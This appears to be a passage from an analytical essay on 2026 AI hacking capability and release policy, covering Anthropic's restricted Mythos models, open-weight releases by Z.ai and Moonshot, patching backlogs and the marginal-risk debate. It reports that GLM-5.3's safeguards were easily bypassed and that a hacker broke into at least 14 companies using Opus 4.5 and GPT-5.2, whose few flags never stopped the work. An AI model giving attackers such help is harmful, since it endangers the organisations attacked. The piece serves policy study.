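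The government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The order most clearly affected legitimate users, including the National Security Agency, which had been using the latest Mythos model. It did not apply to GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published four days into the suspension. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time, and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also questions whether the motive was political.

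Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it ran tests and gave selected security partners access. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. By Anthropic's count, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview also took an average of two weeks to patch, so the delay was long enough to write some patches but left little time to install them.

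Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, launched the model on 23 October, and published the weights within two weeks. Maier found the launch post unusually open about how the company had measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits.

| Decision | Dates in 2026 | Stated reason | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to selected organisations | From 7 April | Safeguards too weak for public release | Over 10,000 serious flaws found by 22 May; number patched by partners unknown |
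| US government bars foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June | National security, without details | Both models unavailable to everyone at first; one new safety filter |
| Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3 | Two weeks from 14 August | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Weights public; remaining safeguards easy to bypass in Anthropic's tests |
| Moonshot filters K3.1 Pro before release | Launch 23 October, weights by 5 November | Reduce hacking ability | Matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges |

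### How much did defenders patch in time?

There is no public figure for how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. Some fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

The record is much better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to the projects' maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the figures for 22 May.

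| Date | Flaws reported | Patched | Share patched | Reported but not patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. If both grew steadily, maintainers had patched roughly 400 of 3,700 reported flaws by the end of August, when the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. At the same patching rate, they would need almost four more years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

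The share is low partly because Anthropic's policy usually gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. If reports came in steadily, about 1,900 of the flaws were less than 90 days old in November. But even if every patch fixed an older flaw, maintainers had patched only about 20% of those.

The figures have other weaknesses. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed duplicates from the November total. If the May total still contained some, part of the apparent improvement comes from better counting. The patch count covers fixes that maintainers have released, whether or not users have installed them.

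Security firms working for Anthropic had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the staff to report them. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies repairing their own code patched flaws faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times the open-source total for the whole period to November, although the flaws may have been less serious. Having paid staff and control over the code seems to have mattered more for patching than access to the strongest model.

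Security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic now answers part of this complaint with a public ledger. Each entry contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of one finding's details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that it has not changed them. The ledger doesn't cover the partners' flaws, which make up most of Glasswing's best-known count.

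### The missing comparison

A patch counts as a benefit of withholding Mythos Preview only if attackers would otherwise have found and used the flaw before anyone fixed it, so even a complete count of patches wouldn't show how much good the restricted release did. If that was true of 5% of the roughly 400 flaws patched by the end of August, the restriction prevented the use of about 20, and if it was true of half, about 200. Nobody has published an estimate of this share.

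Defenders might also have found many of the flaws without Mythos Preview. The closest comparison comes from Mozilla, which found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But the browser versions differed, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and Anthropic itself accepts that publicly available models can find large numbers of them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says that researchers working without such models can too. It also reports AISLE's claim that its agents beat Mythos in several tests, though AISLE sells a competing product.

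The absence of a catastrophe before August has more than one possible explanation. Withholding the model may have prevented a catastrophe, or criminals may have been slow to adopt new tools and would have been equally slow with an open-weight Mythos. Researchers cannot determine which is right because they cannot observe what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights in April.

Only Moonshot's decision came with anything like a control, because the company also trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the data cuts. Comparing the two versions measures the model's skill, but it can't show whether any attacker did less harm because of the cuts.

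### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to think about such comparisons. They argue that the total harm people do with open models is the wrong quantity to judge release by. Some of that harm would have happened anyway, with search engines, older hacking tools or closed models. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the additional harm that open release causes:

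marginal risk = harm with the open model − harm without it

In their framework, the analyst identifies a specific threat, then assesses how much of the risk already exists and how well current defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. When they applied the framework to earlier research, they found too little evidence to judge the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks.

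How much a release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out in successive months and scored about 24%, 32% and 54% on ExploitBench. K3 added eight points over the best open-weight model already available and GLM-5.3 added 22, so together they added 30 points over GLM-5.2. A regulator that compared each release only with the last one could approve a long series of small increases in risk that add up to an increase it would have rejected in a single release.

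The same problem arises when several developers reach the same capability level at about the same time. On Moonshot's own exploit test, K3.1 Pro did slightly worse than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model. Each developer could fairly argue that its release gave attackers little they could not get from the other's model. Both could be right even if attackers would be much worse off had neither model been released.

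The baseline for measuring the marginal risk of open weights should also include closed models. An attacker who already has access to a strong closed model, through a working account or a stolen key, gains less from open weights. Marginal risk therefore rises when closed developers improve their safeguards, because the open-weight model becomes the easier choice.

### The adaptation buffer

The amount of harm a release adds matters, and so does the time defenders have to prepare. Helen Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer, which runs from when a frontier model first reaches a capability to when that capability becomes widely available.

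AISI similarly treats the lag as time to prepare, which doesn't require anyone to stop open release. If a closed model breaks into one kind of network in September, the owners of similar networks can expect open-weight models to do the same some months later, and can set budgets and deadlines accordingly. They don't need access to the closed model, as long as someone publishes what it can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies the same reasoning to the danger of AI systems seizing power, where a six-month lead would give people time to prepare, but considers human misuse more troubling.

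The buffer varied greatly between defenders. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for almost five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. The organisations added in June had at most 12 weeks, and they included the water and health-care bodies that may find rapid change hardest. Everyone else had only the warning and whatever public models they could buy.

The buffer was also shorter than Anthropic had expected. On 2 June the company predicted that many other developers would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. By its own assessment, Z.ai's comparable model arrived in less than three months, although Anthropic's prediction was about many developers rather than one.

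Defenders spent much of the lag finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. Anthropic recognised this and promised in June to shift its support gradually towards reporting flaws, fixing them and installing patches. The record therefore supports AISI's claim that a lag gives defenders an opportunity, but it also shows that finding flaws early is easier than getting them fixed. Unless patching speeds up, a longer lag would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

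### Does release without safeguards help attackers?

Fasano and colleagues studied GLM-5.3 and concluded that its weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". The argument doesn't depend on GLM-5.3 being the best model, because attackers care about the best model that will do the work. If closed developers refuse or ban them, that may be an open-weight model.

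Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any single task, so a tool that helps with many tasks could change it more than one that excels at writing exploits. A privately run agent could let one person manage several intrusions at once, without a company monitoring its use. If Saxe is right, withholding the strongest closed model does little about the more common threat.

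The patch-gap study supports the claim about capability, since GLM-5.3 built working Firefox exploits and no host intervened. Some state-linked hackers have also reportedly preferred DeepSeek because it refuses less. But Anthropic's conclusion is about the means available to attackers, which can grow for some time before damage does. Recorded exploitation has risen modestly so far, and nobody has traced the rise to open weights.

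Uren describes a case that weakens the assumption that closed models would have refused. OALABS Research examined the files of a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker carelessly edited a CV on the server used for the attacks, and often gave the models only vague instructions. The two models flagged a total of ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and none of these flags stopped the work.

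An open-weight model would have given that hacker almost no extra help. The case predates Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic describes as much stronger than any earlier model's. Anthropic's argument is therefore more convincing for the second half of 2026 than for the first, and it depends on the safeguards of closed models continuing to stop people who present an attack as legitimate work.

### Acceleration or catastrophe

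Lambert disagrees with Anthropic mainly about the size of the harm. In early autumn, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. Lambert thought security incidents would clearly have increased, but that the release would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a new kind of disaster. The main evidence was that little had visibly changed since the release of GLM-5.3, a model of similar strength.

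Lambert contrasted this with alarming predictions from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Lambert argued that such warnings amounted to a falsifiable forecast of severe, unprecedented harm, and that the forecast would probably prove wrong. But neither side named a level of damage or a date that would show who was right.

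The release of GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect test of what would have happened if Mythos's weights had been released in April. An attacker with Mythos in April would have faced unrepaired software, but by the end of August the makers of major browsers, operating systems and cloud services had spent months using Mythos Preview to repair their products. If those repairs removed the most dangerous vulnerabilities, restricting access to Mythos is part of the reason the month after GLM-5.3's release was quiet.

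Lambert has a good reply in the patching record. If almost 90% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported still had no patch in November, attackers had plenty of targets left, yet they caused no general collapse. That suggests something other than a shortage of flaws was limiting them. The reply is weaker if defenders' few patches covered the most important software, but the public figures can't show whether they did.

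After the October disclosures, Lambert was less confident and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. Lambert now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it builds and updates software, and gave more credit to the AI safety writers who had predicted instability but not ruin. Both sides now expect more attacks and a costly adjustment, but they disagree about whether public infrastructure will fail along the way.

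Lambert also claims that open models provide balance, because closed developers can choose which defenders get their best tools and open weights give the others something to work with. Lambert had been more cautious about cyber than about earlier scares, conceding in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in April that a Mythos-level open model was a "more nuanced" case. That essay also argued that the best open-weight models could not yet match closed ones as reliable agents. K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's ranges have since weakened that argument, at least for hacking.

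### Is restriction pointless?

Uren called efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on better security. Uren argues that strict safeguards can't solve the problem because a criminal and a legitimate tester may make the same request, and a model can't distinguish them without information about the user's intent.

The June order is good evidence for part of this, because it removed two closed models from hospitals, banks and government agencies while leaving every open-weight model available. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only "organizations that desperately need to test their systems and code". The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models has a similar gap. The Next Web reports that it covers certain closed frontier models but apparently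 not open-weight ones.

The order was unusually blunt, however, so its failure is little evidence about a programme like Glasswing. Temporary restriction can also matter. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest range on every attempt, while K3.1 Pro never did, so there was still a capability to withhold for that kind of target. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the developer Willison (2026) supported the April decision because software makers needed time to prepare.

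Uren also expected everyone to have a model like Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer. K3.1 Pro reached that level on some tests within four months of the prediction, but it needs about 20 data-centre chips to run at a practical speed. Uren's conclusion fits ordinary hacking well, since older models were already good enough for the Addis Ababa hacker. It fits attacks on well-defended networks less well, because open-weight models were still a few months behind the frontier there.

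### Defenders who need open weights

Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that open models strengthen defence, as GLM-5.2 did when his company investigated the July breach. He says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, because defenders can share what works. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* cites the case as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can, and concludes that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". The patching record supports his point about speed. One defender's fix can protect millions of machines, but only after their owners install it, whereas an attacker can copy a working exploit immediately.

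Hugging Face is also not a typical defender. It employs AI specialists and could use an open-weight model during an emergency, which few hospitals could do. Closed models refused its legitimate work, a problem their developers can partly fix. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for instance, lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards.

Approved access still leaves the developer or a government in control of the model. Under the June order, customers lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening and did not get it back for almost three weeks. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a defender who has already downloaded it. This is a better argument for open weights than the claim that defenders will outpace attackers, because it does not depend on defenders being faster.

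Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models lies outside security. She argues in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) that openness prevents a mass concentration of power and treats the technology as a public good. Marginal risk measures only the danger a release adds, so it can't settle whether these benefits justify that danger. Someone could agree with Anthropic about the added danger and still accept it to keep control of AI out of a few companies' hands.

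### Commercial interests

Anthropic and OpenAI lose business when customers switch to cheaper open-weight models, so they also have a commercial reason to warn about those models. According to Lawfare, an anonymous source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The Next Web notes that Anthropic used to object to open weights mainly because of intellectual property theft and now emphasises safety. That change could be tactical, but open-weight models also became far better at hacking in the meantime.

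Supporters of openness also have money at stake. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. They fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to produce more open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Nvidia also sells chips to closed developers and was a founding partner of Glasswing.

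Given these interests, statements that hurt the speaker's own case deserve more weight. Anthropic acknowledged that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control the model after release. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance, although OpenAI would benefit if people believed that its Chinese rivals had merely copied American models. If Ball is right, capable open-weight models would still appear even if closed developers blocked every attempt to copy their models.
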